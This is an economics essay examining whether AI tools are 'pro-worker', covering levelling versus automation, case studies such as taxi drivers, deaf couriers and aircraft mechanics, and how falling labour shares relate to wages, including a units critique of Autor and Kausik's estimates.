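Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson can fairly reply that they call the effects of levelling on workers mixed, not bad. They would presumably say the same of mass literacy, which ended the scribes' pay premium and helped nearly everyone else. They ask whether anyone already does the work that a technology makes possible. Johnson told MIT Sloan that expertise tends to gain value when people do "new things that humans hadn't done before". The three economists even recommend a levelling policy, which is to loosen occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners with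 good AI tools can do some of what doctors do.

Schooling also differs from many levelling tools because it adds to what a person knows, while a tool may remove the need for that knowledge. In the model in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), people build skills by doing tasks that stretch them, so when tasks become easier, people learn less and average skill falls.

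These replies show that the authors do not oppose the spread of skills, but the replies also make the label less useful as a guide for policy, because a government that funded only "unambiguously pro-worker" projects would not fund literacy classes.

### Four meanings of "worker"

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a "worker". The word can mean incumbents, who already earn their living from a skill, or entrants, who could do the work if it became easier. It can also mean workers as consumers, who pay less when other people's work gets cheaper, or labour as a whole, measured by total or average pay across the economy. Gans defends schooling by citing its effects on entrants and on labour as a whole. The claim that new tasks create "only winners" also requires that no incumbent loses.

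Workers already in an occupation and those entering it often have different interests. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares official descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, using the rarity and specialisation of the vocabulary to judge how expert each task was. Relative to other occupations, those that lost their more expert tasks tended to see pay fall and employment rise, while those that lost their simpler tasks tended to see pay rise and employment fall.

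Computers took over routine work from both stock clerks and accounting clerks, for example. The stock clerks' remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving. The number of stock clerks rose from 538,000 in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The accounting clerks kept the work that needed judgement. Their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, but about half a million of their jobs disappeared.

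The case of accounting clerks complicates the view that automation is not pro-worker because it devalues expertise, since automation made the remaining clerks' expertise more valuable. Under a definition based on the value of expertise, their outcome was better than that of stock clerks, whose occupation nearly tripled in size. Autor and Thompson admit another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that businesses needed fewer of them as each one got more done.

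Automating a scarce skill can also raise workers' total pay. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) models a job that combines a skilled task with one that anybody can do. Firms hire only skilled people for it because splitting the job between two workers is inefficient. If AI takes over the skilled task, firms can hire anyone for the rest. Suppose one worker in three has the skill and earns 50 cents an hour, while the others earn 20 cents elsewhere. If AI costs 30% of what it produces, and splitting the job wastes 40% of output, everybody can earn 42 cents. The skilled third lose 8 cents and the others gain 22. If everyone had the skill to begin with, adopting the same AI would cut everyone's pay from 50 cents to 42. The example assumes that workers receive the whole surplus, which is the best case for them.

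Althoff and Reichardt estimated the effects of AI on the whole American labour market, using career histories from a long-running survey and language models' ratings of what AI could do to each task. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio of high to low pay (the 90th percentile to the 10th) falls by 24%. The gap narrows mainly because of levelling, which they call simplification, while most of the rise in average pay comes from automation and from tools that speed people up. The occupations that add the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most.

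These gains assume that everybody adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allowed for the cost of adopting it, which is higher for less skilled workers, the gap still narrowed by 15%, but the rise in average pay shrank to 0.3%. Levelling may therefore be much more reliable at reducing inequality than at raising average pay.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson apply their definition to real and imaginary tools. The table lists the effects on incumbents, entrants and workers as consumers. The authors do not estimate any tool's effect on labour as a whole.

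| Tool | Incumbents | Entrants | Workers as consumers | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Maintenance Automator (hypothetical) | Mechanics lose pay | Gain a job once closed to them | Fewer delays | Not pro-worker |
| AMT Assistant (hypothetical) | Harder work, but more competition | Learn faster | Cheaper, better repairs | Close to pro-worker |
| AMT Liftoff (hypothetical) | Almost none exist | Gain a new trade | Some benefit | Pro-worker |
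| Pulse oximeter | Blood-drawing and laboratory staff lose work | Medical technicians gain | Faster readings | Ambiguous |
| Ride-hailing apps | Taxi drivers lose pay | Gain a job | Easier travel | Not pro-worker |
| AI patent search | Depends on how the office uses it | Little effect | Better patents | Tentatively pro-worker |
| Speech tool for couriers | Deaf couriers gain | Easier for deaf people to start | Fewer late meals | Pro-worker |

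The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need specialised training, and federal certification to work unsupervised. A tool called the Automator would use cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through the same repairs. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for training that the job no longer needs, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

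That much is nearly certain, but the Automator's classification is not. The authors call it pure automation, though as long as a person holds the screwdriver, it works much like the oximeter, because the device supplies the expertise and someone with less training does the rest. The authors accept that it would open the job to people who would otherwise earn less, and make pilots more valuable because they would spend less time grounded. The main difference is that the Automator's developers hope to replace people with robots eventually. Until they do, "ambiguous" seems a fairer label than "not pro-worker".

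The AMT Assistant requires a trained user. It recommends tests, fills in regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots. Junior mechanics would reach expert level sooner and compete with senior ones for ordinary repairs, while mechanics at every level could take on rare faults that had been beyond them. The authors think this makes it mostly pro-worker, but if there are few rare faults to fix, senior mechanics would mainly face more competition.

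AMT Liftoff would train aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The authors are confident that it counts as pro-worker because almost nobody does this work yet. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and it can only be roughly true, since companies they name, such as SpaceX and Blue Origin, already launch rockets.

Even if it were exactly true, today's trainees would be incumbents within a few years. An improved "Liftoff II" might then train their competitors faster, giving them the same complaint as the senior mechanics. The authors raise this point themselves but say it worries them less, because most people dislike competition in practice and pro-worker AI can't change that.

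Under this concession, the claim that new tasks create only winners can be true when a technology arrives, but not of all its later effects. The fading pay premium on new job titles suggests that the early advantage wears off. If the competition that future space technicians face is a normal part of working life, the authors need a reason to count competition against a technology when it affects taxi drivers. They could argue that taxi drivers spent years learning a city's streets under the old conditions, whereas people entering a new trade know that others will follow. But that is an argument about sudden losses, and it would apply to levelling and automation alike.

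### Oximeters and taxis

How the pulse oximeter is classified depends on how broadly a task is defined. If the task is finding out a patient's blood oxygen level, people were already doing it, and the oximeter only changed who could. But its finger sensor can also track the level continuously, which was impossible with periodic blood draws. If continuous monitoring is a separate task, the oximeter created new work as well. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that "one can define tasks broadly or narrowly". They give no pay or employment figures for the device, so "ambiguous" is a reasonable label, but nobody has tested it.

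Before satellite navigation, detailed knowledge of a city's streets was scarce. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to pass a test on it, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe. Uber and Lyft combined digital maps with an app for finding passengers, so nearly anyone with a car and a licence could compete with taxi drivers.

Acemoglu and colleagues say in their main text that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018. The counts in their endnote, 288,971 and 780,371, amount to a rise of 170%, and lecture slides from MIT (2026) give 209%. Over the same years, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers. Autor's co-author Neil Thompson described the result to MIT Sloan as "lower wages, but many more drivers".

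On the endnote's figures, the number of drivers rose to 2.7 times its earlier level while each driver's earnings fell about 18% relative to the average worker's, so drivers' combined earnings more than doubled on that relative measure. This does not show that labour as a whole gained, because the new drivers gave up other work or leisure. The authors infer from the number of new drivers that these people preferred driving to their alternatives.

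The fall in relative pay also overstates what a typical full-time driver lost. It is based on annual earnings, so people who drove for a few hours a week would have pulled down the average even if hourly pay had stayed the same. The comparison also starts nearly a decade before Uber existed. Still, research that both groups of authors cite found that Uber's arrival did reduce taxi drivers' earnings.

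The authors do not classify ride-hailing as pro-worker, but they say that it benefited passengers and created many jobs, and that new drivers now vastly outnumber the original ones. Anyone who gives both groups of drivers equal weight could reasonably disagree with the classification. Self-driving taxis are a simpler case because they would take work from both groups.

### Patent examiners and couriers

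Since 2021, the US Patent and Trademark Office has been adding AI to the software that its examiners use to check whether an invention is new. One feature, More Like This, finds documents similar to one that an examiner has already marked as relevant, even when the wording differs. Before, an examiner might have spent a day on keyword searches for a single application. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features.

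Whether this tool is pro-worker depends on what happens to the time it saves. If examiners use that time to compare inventions more thoroughly than they could before, they are doing new work and their judgement becomes more valuable. If the office raises its quotas or hires fewer people, the tool has only saved labour. The paper tentatively calls the tool pro-worker but has no evidence on examiners' pay or numbers.

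Gans has the same doubt about their AI aid for teachers, which would suggest how to group pupils and what to teach each group. The authors hope it would make teachers more effective and lead schools to hire more of them. Gans likes the idea but points out that it might also let more people teach well, which would make it a levelling tool. Since such effects are hard to predict, he would rather begin by looking for a market failure than by classifying tools.

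The tool with the best evidence helps deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers in China. Couriers often need to phone customers to get into a building. A food-delivery platform introduced an AI system that makes these calls from prompts the courier chooses. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared deaf and hearing couriers before and after the change.

Deaf couriers had been earning 10% less an hour, and the tool closed about a third of that gap. Two of the researchers told the Hoover Institution (2026) that it also closed about two-thirds of the gap in bad customer ratings, for which couriers are fined. Profoundly deaf couriers benefited most. The platform's profit on deaf couriers rose too, and its main rival soon introduced a similar tool.

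All the sources agree that deaf couriers gained, but they differ on some details. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the tool closed the ratings gap completely and that the platform introduced it in 2024, while the researchers date its introduction to mid-2022. The researchers say that the tool closed about three-quarters of the gap in speed at the customer's door. City News Service, reporting research by their co-author Zhe Yuan, describes a smaller improvement, from 27 seconds slower than other couriers to 16.7.

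Hearing couriers are the most likely to have lost out, because they may have received slightly fewer orders as deaf couriers worked longer hours. Comparing the two groups would not detect this, because a loss to hearing couriers looks the same as a gain to deaf couriers. But the platform has millions of couriers, so any loss to each of them was probably tiny.

Judged by its type, this tool should fail the authors' test, because making a phone call is not a new task and the AI does it in place of the courier. They still count it as pro-worker because it makes the couriers' main skill, getting food to customers, more valuable. This suggests that a better way to judge levelling tools is by whether anyone was earning a premium for the ability the tool spreads. Couriers earned nothing extra for being able to use a telephone, but taxi drivers did earn a premium for knowing the streets, so they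 lost out when everybody had a map.

### When the same software could do either

Even that test doesn't settle whether Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners, and Amazon's Flex app for delivery drivers are pro-worker. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It advises cleaners, uses a camera to check that each job meets the contract, and directs them back to anything they missed. Employers may save on training and supervision. Flex also directs and checks people's work, but its purpose appears to be central control.

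Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson attribute the difference between the two tools to intention more than technology, and intentions can change. They don't know which design works better, or whether employers will decide it is more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. The camera checks that help cleaners remove stains could also help a manager discipline a cleaner who works too slowly. A public body that paid for the software would therefore need some say over how employers used it.

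## When a falling labour share goes with rising wages

A public body with such a say would still need a way to tell whether workers as a whole were gaining. The labour share is a poor guide to pay, though it is an obvious number to watch. The average wage (w) equals the labour share (s) times output per hour (Y/L), so it can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows fast enough.

Suppose the share falls from 60% to 55%. Output per hour must then grow by about 9.1% (60/55 − 1) to keep the average wage unchanged. Growth of 5% would lower the wage by nearly 4%, and growth of 15% would raise it by more than 5%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take a little over four years to grow by 9.1%. A five-point fall in the share over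 two years would therefore cut the average wage, but the same fall over twenty years would leave it 39% higher, compared with 52% if the share had stayed at 60%.

This calculation measures the hourly wage in terms of what firms produce, but workers also buy imports and pay rent. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, notes that a falling share means productivity, prices or both are growing faster than wages. If output per hour grows by 10% while the share drops from 60% to 55%, the wage rises by 0.8% in terms of output. But if the things workers buy become 2% more expensive relative to the things they make, their buying power falls by about 1%.

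The United States has recently seen a mild case of wages rising while the labour share falls. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by econjared, quotes figures showing that real hourly wages have risen by 3% since the end of 2019 while profits have risen by 50%. These figures don't show what caused the share to fall, and the cause largely determines whether wages rise.

### Why automation separates the two

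In the task model, automation lowers the labour share and raises the average wage at the same time. Two formulas from the chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues give the sizes, for a small amount of automation. Let D be the fraction of labour's tasks that machines take over, weighted by pay, and let π be the proportion of each task's cost that the machine saves. Then, in simplified form:

change in s = −s × D × (1 − (1 − λ) × π)

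percentage change in the average wage = D × π

The expression in brackets is positive whenever λ is below 1, so the labour share always falls. The wage always rises, because firms adopt a machine only if it saves them money.

The wage formula rests on an argument about costs. When machines make a task cheaper, the cost of producing a unit of output falls, and competition prevents firms from keeping the saving. The price of machines stays the same because firms can buy as many as they like at that price. Firms therefore bid up wages until the unit cost returns to its original level. If wages make up 60% of costs, an improvement that cuts costs by 1% raises the average wage by about 1.7%. *Automation*, a review of the field (Restrepo 2023), traces this idea to the economist Herbert Simon in 1965.

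The average can hide large losses. Suppose that the labour share is 60% and λ is 0.5, and that machines take over 10% of the tasks of a group that earns a fifth of all pay. Labour as a whole then loses 2% of its tasks. If the displaced workers cannot move into other tasks, the formulas give these results:

| Cost saved on each task | Labour share afterwards | Output per hour | Average wage | Wage of displaced group | Wage of everyone else |
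|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.8% | +2.0% | +0.02% | −16.0% | +4.0% |
| 30% | 59.0% | +2.3% | +0.6% | −15.4% | +4.6% |
| 60% | 59.2% | +2.6% | +1.2% | −14.8% | +5.2% |

The top row shows "so-so" automation. A machine that saves sixty times as much would leave the displaced group only slightly better off than the machine in that row does, and even one that cost nothing to run would leave the group about 12% worse off. This is because the group bears the whole loss of tasks, while all workers share the gain from cheaper production.

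Output per hour rises by 2% in the top row although the average wage barely changes, because the extra output goes into making the machines that now do the work. A government that looked only at output per hour could therefore mistake the technology for a success. The labour share is little better as a test, since it falls by about a percentage point in every row, whether the average wage rises by 1.2% or hardly at all. It falls slightly more in the top row, where the machine is worst.

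These losses shrink if displaced workers can find other work easily. According to Restrepo, a displaced group's real pay falls only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the machine saves little money. If they could move by accepting only a tiny pay cut, everyone's wage would change by about the same amount, a rise of 0.6% in the middle row. The American labour market is somewhere between the two extremes, since displaced groups bear a little under half of the impact.

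The chapter estimates that automation raised average pay in the United States by 4.4% between 1980 and 2016, and Restrepo cites an earlier estimate of 6% since 1980. So the technologies behind about half of the fall in industries' labour shares probably also made the average worker slightly better off, by less than 0.2% a year on either estimate.

Wages and the labour share diverged more sharply in industries that adopted robots. Restrepo summarises a study by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who followed industries in a number of mostly European countries from 1993 to 2007. Going from no robots to the number that car makers use was associated with at least a near-doubling of output per worker, but average wages only about 10% higher. The labour share in such an industry therefore fell by roughly half. These results do not show how robots affected pay in other industries, and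 Restrepo warns that such comparisons miss the effects on workers who leave the industry and look for jobs in others.

### When the conditions fail

The average-wage result depends on an elastic supply of capital, competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). It may not hold if any of these conditions fails.

The condition on capital is the most likely to fail in the short run, because factories and data centres take time to build. In the chapter's version of the model with λ equal to 1, if the stock of machines is fixed and the existing machines spread over the newly automated tasks, a small change moves the average wage by D × (s × π − 1). With s at 60%, D at 2% and π at 30%, output rises by 0.36% but the average wage falls by 1.6%. The return to owning a machine rises by 3.4%, because there is now more work for each one.

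To raise the average wage with a fixed stock of machines, π would have to exceed 1/s, which means that machines would have to do the work for about a fifth of what people cost. The high return on machines gives firms a reason to build more of them. As they do, the return falls and wages recover. Once the return is back to its old level, the average wage is 0.6% higher than before. So in the model, automation can lower both the labour share and average pay for a time. How long this lasts depends on how quickly firms can add capital.

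Competition matters because it makes firms pass on their savings to customers. In the middle row of the table, automation cuts the cost of output by 0.36%. If a very small increase in market power lets firms raise the ratio of price to cost by the same 0.36%, the average wage doesn't rise at all, and the displaced workers still lose their tasks.

The labour market has to be competitive too. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that pays a premium, and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the firm $5 an hour, but the displaced worker loses $10. Even if the whole $5 reaches workers through lower prices, workers as a group are $5 an hour worse off. In a competitive market this can't happen, because the displaced worker could earn $30 in another job.

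Under constant returns, wages and payments for capital use up all of output. If land, minerals or some other scarce input limits production, doubling the workers and machines yields less than double the output, and the owner of the scarce input collects part of the saving. Increasing returns can raise wages by more than the formula implies, because production gets cheaper as output grows. But firms with increasing returns lose money if they price at the cost of the last unit, so they need some market power to survive. How much wages rise then depends partly on how much of the gain these firms keep.

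### Autor and Kausik's wage-maximising labour share

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, and that labour shares in rich countries are higher than is good for wages. They published the paper in January 2026, a month before the Hamilton Project paper that Autor wrote with two others.

They start with a family of production functions, Y(K, L, s), one for each possible labour share. Each function describes an economy that uses machines more or less intensively. With constant returns, output per hour depends only on capital per hour, k, and on the labour share. The wage is therefore

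w = s × Y(k, 1, s)

Raising s gives workers a larger share of output, but an economy that gives more of its tasks to people may produce less with the same capital. The wage is zero at s = 0, while at s = 1 workers receive all the output but produce it without machines. The best labour share for workers may therefore be somewhere in between.

Wages peak where the loss from a smaller labour share s cancels the gain from higher output Y, at s = −1/(∂ln Y/∂s). The theorem shows that the wage-maximising share and the maximum wage depend only on k. It also shows that if such a peak exists and output satisfies a curvature condition there, the peak is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1. When the labour share is above its wage-maximising level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. Once the share is below that level, more automation lowers both.

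The first part holds because once k is fixed, only s can vary, so the best s can depend only on k. This proof does not give the value of the best s, which depends on the shape of the whole family of production functions, and in particular on how much output an economy would gain or lose by shifting tasks to machines. The claim about actual countries therefore rests on the paper's estimates.

Autor and Kausik used a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a standard form in which a single number, σ, measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. They fitted an approximation of it to American data from 1954 to 2019, and to pooled data for Japan, the United Kingdom and nine EU countries from the mid-1990s to about 2021. They estimated σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, though the second estimate is imprecise.

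They conclude that a fall in the labour share would raise average wages in all twelve countries, least in Italy and most in Denmark. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.40%. The smaller share would by itself cut the wage by 1%, so output per hour would have to rise by about 3.4%. They regard the US estimate as the most reliable because it draws on the longest run of data.

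They then break down past wage growth and find that growth in productivity and in capital per hour explains most of it. The American labour share fell by an average of 0.1% a year from 1954 to 2019, and they credit this fall with 15.7% of real wage growth. In the other eleven countries the share rose by about 0.06% a year, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

Autor and Kausik limit their analysis to falls in the labour share that come from new products, new production methods or capital accumulation. If firms lower the share by using market power or taking back wage premiums, wages should fall directly. They list changes in market structure and weaker unions among the leading explanations for the American decline, but they attribute the whole decline to innovation when calculating their 15.7% figure. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that rising markups lowered average pay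 by 3.9% after 1980. If that is roughly right, then by Autor and Kausik's own reasoning, part of the fall in the labour share reduced workers' pay.

Their other concern is who owns the capital. Higher wages could let workers invest more and so receive part of capital's growing share. The authors see risks to democracy if workers own little capital, and they compare such an economy with mineral-rich countries, where labour shares are often low and a few people control most of the wealth. Norway is their counterexample, because it puts its oil revenue into a public fund. They also accept that average wages can rise while pay in some sectors falls. A wage formula cannot settle whether a country should accept a lower labour share in return for higher output.

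### Counting capital in dollars or thousands of dollars

The American estimate has a more basic problem, which shows up in the simplest case. The derivation below uses the paper's formula but does not appear in the paper.

When σ equals 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output per hour is

Y/L = A × k^(1 − s)

where A is TFP. The authors' American estimate of σ is close to 1, so this is a fair approximation to their model. The wage is s × A × k^(1 − s). Keep A and k fixed, and the percentage change in the wage for each 1% rise in the labour share is

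1 − s × ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 1 is the direct effect, and s × ln k is the output lost by using machines less.

This should be a pure number, since it compares one percentage with another. But ln k depends on the units in which someone measures capital. Working backwards from the authors' figure of 2.40, with a labour share of about 62%, gives American capital of roughly $180 per hour worked. The same economy then looks like this:

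| Units for capital per hour | k | ln k | Effect on the wage of a 1% rise in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | 9.80 | −5.1% |
| Dollars | 180 | 5.19 | −2.2% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −1.71 | +2.1% |

A falling labour share raises wages when the calculation is in dollars and lowers them by about as much when it is in thousands of dollars, even though the economy is the same in both rows. The figure in the dollar row is −2.2 rather than −2.4 because the formula has a small extra term when σ is not exactly 1.

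The trouble comes from holding A fixed while s changes. If the labour share falls from 62% to 61% and capital is measured in dollars, output per hour is multiplied by 180^0.01, a gain of 5.3%. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, output per hour is multiplied by 0.18^0.01, a loss of 1.7%. Raising k to a different power leaves output unchanged only when k equals 1, so the choice of units sets the level of capital at which automation makes no difference. That level is $1 of machinery per hour worked when capital is measured in dollars and $1,000 when it is measured in thousands. The United States has about $180, which lies between the two, so the change in units turns a gain into a loss.

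The implied best labour share is just as fragile, because it depends on the units in which capital is measured. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is 1/ln k, which is about 19% with capital in dollars. This implausibly implies that cutting the American labour share from 62% to 19%, with no more capital and no better technology, would nearly triple the average wage. With capital in thousands of dollars, the formula implies, also implausibly, that wages are highest at a labour share of 100%, when people do everything by hand.

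Autor and Kausik converted yen, kroner, kronor and pounds into euros to give countries common units, but that conversion affects the result too. A euro was worth about 134 yen at their exchange rate, so leaving Japan's capital in yen would have added 4.9 to ln k. With a labour share of 60%, that would change the estimated effect on wages by about three percentage points. Their choice of euros over thousands of euros was no less arbitrary than the choice between yen and euros.

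Their regression does not remove the problem. Before fitting the model, they subtract (1 − s) × ln k from the data, which builds in the choice of units. The regression's constant can absorb a fixed difference in scale, but changing units also adds a term that varies with s, which the constant cannot absorb. The small margin of error around 2.40 covers only the estimate of σ. A better test would estimate from the data the level of capital at which a change in the labour share leaves output unaffected.

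The authors could reply that the parts of their wage-growth calculation add up to within about 1% of actual American wage growth. This is some evidence in their favour, because different units would change the sum. But other influences on output per hour that the calculation omits, such as better education, could explain the same part of wage growth.

Economists who work with CES functions often avoid the units problem by normalising, or measuring output and capital relative to a baseline year. The formula then becomes 1 − s × ln(k/k₀), where k₀ is capital per hour in the baseline year. Because k/k₀ is a ratio, units drop out. In the baseline year the effect is exactly 1, so a 1% fall in the labour share cuts the wage by 1%. With a labour share of 62%, a falling share would raise wages only once capital per hour had grown to about five times its baseline level. The result still depends on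 which baseline year is chosen, but a baseline year is easy to interpret.

Standard growth accounting gives the same answer for a small change. It measures TFP growth as output growth minus the growth of each input, weighted by that input's current share of income. If capital and hours are fixed, any extra output from automation counts as TFP growth. If TFP is also fixed, output cannot grow, and the wage changes in proportion to the labour share.

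The task model also gives a way to judge the size of the American estimate, because it replaces ln k with a quantity that has an economic meaning. With λ equal to 1 and a fixed stock of machines, the effect of a 1% rise in the labour share on wages is 1 − s × π, where π is again the saving from automation (strictly, the logarithm of the ratio of labour's cost to the machine's). An effect of −2.40 would require machines to do the newly automated work for about 1/240 of what people charge, and firms rarely pass up savings that large. With the 30% saving that Acemoglu and colleagues took from studies of industrial robots, the effect is about +0.8, so wages and the labour share fall together until firms add more machines.

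None of this shows that the falling share lowered American wages. The theorem still holds, because it applies to any fully specified family of production functions, and automation can raise average pay. But the evidence does not establish that labour shares in all twelve countries are above the best level for wages, or support the figure of 15.7%. With capital in thousands of dollars, the Cobb-Douglas formula would imply that the same fall in the share reduced wage growth by around 13%. The calculation does not appear to have been revised, as MIT still listed *Resolving the automation paradox* as a January working paper in August 2026.

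*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises an older objection to any calculation that treats capital as one quantity. The Cambridge objection, as economists call it, is that no single number can consistently add up different kinds of capital, such as office blocks and software. The paper also cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and markups rather than productive machinery. A rise in rents would lower the labour share without automating anything, and there is no reason to expect it to raise wages.

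### Two thresholds for AI

In a model without the units problem, the labour share can still fall while wages rise, under explicit conditions. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital from buildings and ordinary machinery. Labour and AI combine into a bundle, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, measures how readily firms swap one for the other. Physical capital earns a constant fraction of income, α, which he sets at 0.33.

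Yango shows that when firms acquire 10% more AI capital, the labour share falls only if σ is above 1, and the wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, or about 3.03. Between those values, AI raises the wage and lowers the labour share. At his setting of σ = 2, output rises by 1.38% and the labour share falls by 1.03%, so the wage rises by 0.35%.

He separates the wage effect into the same two forces as the task model. The productivity effect is the rise in output per worker, which happens whatever σ is. The displacement effect equals the fall in the labour share. The wage rises if the productivity effect is larger.

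Yango's thresholds apply when physical capital and hours worked stay the same while AI expands. If physical capital can also grow until its return is back to normal, wages have no threshold and rise at every finite value of σ, though by less as σ grows. The table shows both cases for 10% more AI capital. The final column is derived from Yango's production function, and every row keeps AI's share of the labour–AI bundle at his baseline of about 21%.

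| σ | Labour share | Wage, physical capital fixed | Wage, physical capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.1% | +3.4% | +4.1% |
| 1 | 0 | +1.4% | +2.1% |
| 2 | −1.0% | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| 3.03 | −1.4% | 0 | +0.7% |
| 10 | −1.9% | −0.5% | +0.2% |

Whether the labour share falls does not depend on physical capital. In the bottom row, where AI is close to a perfect substitute for people, the share drops by almost 2% and the wage either falls or barely moves. An economy could stay in that state as long as other investment lagged behind AI.

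How likely each row is depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI. For the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in general, Yango cites surveys with estimates of 0.4 to 0.6, other work with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, and one estimate of about 1.3. He calls his choice of 2 conservative, which is true for wages because lower values make the gain larger. It isn't conservative for the labour share, because most of the estimates he cites are below 1, and in his model those values would make AI *raise* labour's share. His prediction of a falling share depends on AI being easier to substitute for people than most capital has been.

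The task model does not need that assumption. Restrepo explains that automation lowers the labour share of the firms that adopt it whether the elasticity between capital and labour is above or below 1. An elasticity describes how firms respond when the price of an input changes, while automation changes which tasks machines can do. Yango's 10% is an increase in the AI that firms already use. If better AI takes over tasks that only people could do before, the labour share can fall even at the low elasticities that most studies find. Applying a threshold of 1 to AI therefore requires knowing which of these is happening, and in practice both probably are.

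Yango also simulated a temporary improvement in AI in his full model, in which savings and hours worked can respond. Total saving hardly changes at first, so investment in AI displaces other investment and the stock of physical capital shrinks. A 1% improvement in AI still raises the wage, but only by about 0.03%.

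## When new tasks in one industry lower wages across the economy

Automation can lower the labour share while raising average pay. In an economy with a single industry, new tasks for workers raise both. Acemoglu and colleagues write in their handbook chapter that technologies creating new tasks for workers "always increase their wages", and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, make the same claim about total pay and the labour share. Both claims hold in a single-industry economy, but when several industries compete for the same workers, machines and customers, new tasks in one of them can leave workers worse off.

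### Why the claim holds with one industry

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks raise output, because firms adopt them only when they cut costs, and raise the labour share, because people do them. Total pay is output times the labour share, so it must also rise, and if hours worked stay the same, so does the average wage. This holds even if the economy cannot add machines.

The handbook chapter allows for several groups of workers and an elastic supply of capital. Suppose one group earns a fraction f of all pay and receives new tasks equal to a proportion n of those it already has. If no group can take over another's tasks, the chapter's equations give

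percentage change in the group's wage = (1/λ) × n × [1 − f × (1 − λ × π)]

where π is the surplus from a new task, roughly what it is worth beyond its cost. Since f is at most 1 and π is positive, the bracket is always positive, and the group always gains.

The same equations imply that new tasks for one group can lower other workers' wages. If a group that earns a fifth of all pay gets 10% more tasks, with λ at 0.5 and π at 30%, its wage rises by 16.6% and the average wage by 0.6%. The wage of all other workers falls by 3.4%, because the new tasks reduce the weight of the old ones. If workers could switch tasks easily, everyone's wage would rise by 0.6%.

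### When the growing industry needs mostly machines

Suppose a country has two industries. Labour makes up 40% of costs in industry 1 (say, chip-making) and 70% in industry 2 (say, furniture). The country sells both products at prices set by the world market, and it has a fixed amount of capital and labour. All workers are alike and can change industry. New tasks then cut costs in industry 1 by 1%.

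Competition keeps each industry's costs equal to its price. In industry 1, wages and the return to capital must therefore rise by enough, taken together, to use up the 1% saving. Industry 2 has saved nothing, so a rise in one must offset a fall in the other:

0.4 × change in wage + 0.6 × change in return to capital = 1%

0.7 × change in wage + 0.3 × change in return to capital = 0

In the only solution, the wage falls by 1% and the return to capital rises by 2.3%. Since the prices of goods have not changed, real wages also fall by 1%, including for workers doing the new tasks.

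The wage falls because industry 1 uses more capital and less labour per dollar of output than industry 2. Expanding industry 1 by $100 takes $60 of capital and $40 of labour, but shrinking industry 2 by $100 releases only $30 of capital, along with $70 of labour. Firms compete for the scarce capital, and at the old wage there are more workers available than they want to hire. The new tasks increase industry 1's demand for labour, but this affects only the size of each industry, and neither equation has a term for it.

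The algebra goes back to *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models* (Jones, 1965), which treats a fall in an industry's costs much like a rise in its price. If the 1% saving comes in industry 2 instead, the wage rises by 2% and the return to capital falls by 1.3%, whether the saving comes from new tasks or from automation. Under these assumptions, automating furniture-making would raise wages and creating new tasks in chip-making would lower them.

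### The quarrel over sector bias

Economists argued about this result in the 1990s while trying to explain why the gap between skilled and unskilled pay had widened in the United States. Many labour economists blamed technology that favoured skilled workers, which they called factor bias. Some trade economists replied that the pay gap depended instead on sector bias, meaning which industries the technology improved. The algebra is the same as above, with skilled and unskilled workers in place of capital and labour.

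Leamer's *Trade, Wages and Revolving Door Ideas* applied trade theory to data on 450 American manufacturing industries from 1970 onwards. The estimates varied widely in size depending on the model and the data, but all of them suggested that technology had reduced inequality. Leamer had little confidence in them because the data only separated production workers from other staff, which is a poor measure of skill.

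Krugman (1995) thought the two sides were imagining different events. Leamer's approach treated new technology as arriving in one country that faced given world prices. Most economists who blamed technology for inequality pictured it arriving at once in many countries that together form a more or less closed economy. Krugman noted that the two approaches can give "radically different predictions". He later wrote in *Technology, trade and factor prices* that factor bias is irrelevant only if the country is too small to affect world prices and the technology improves nowhere else.

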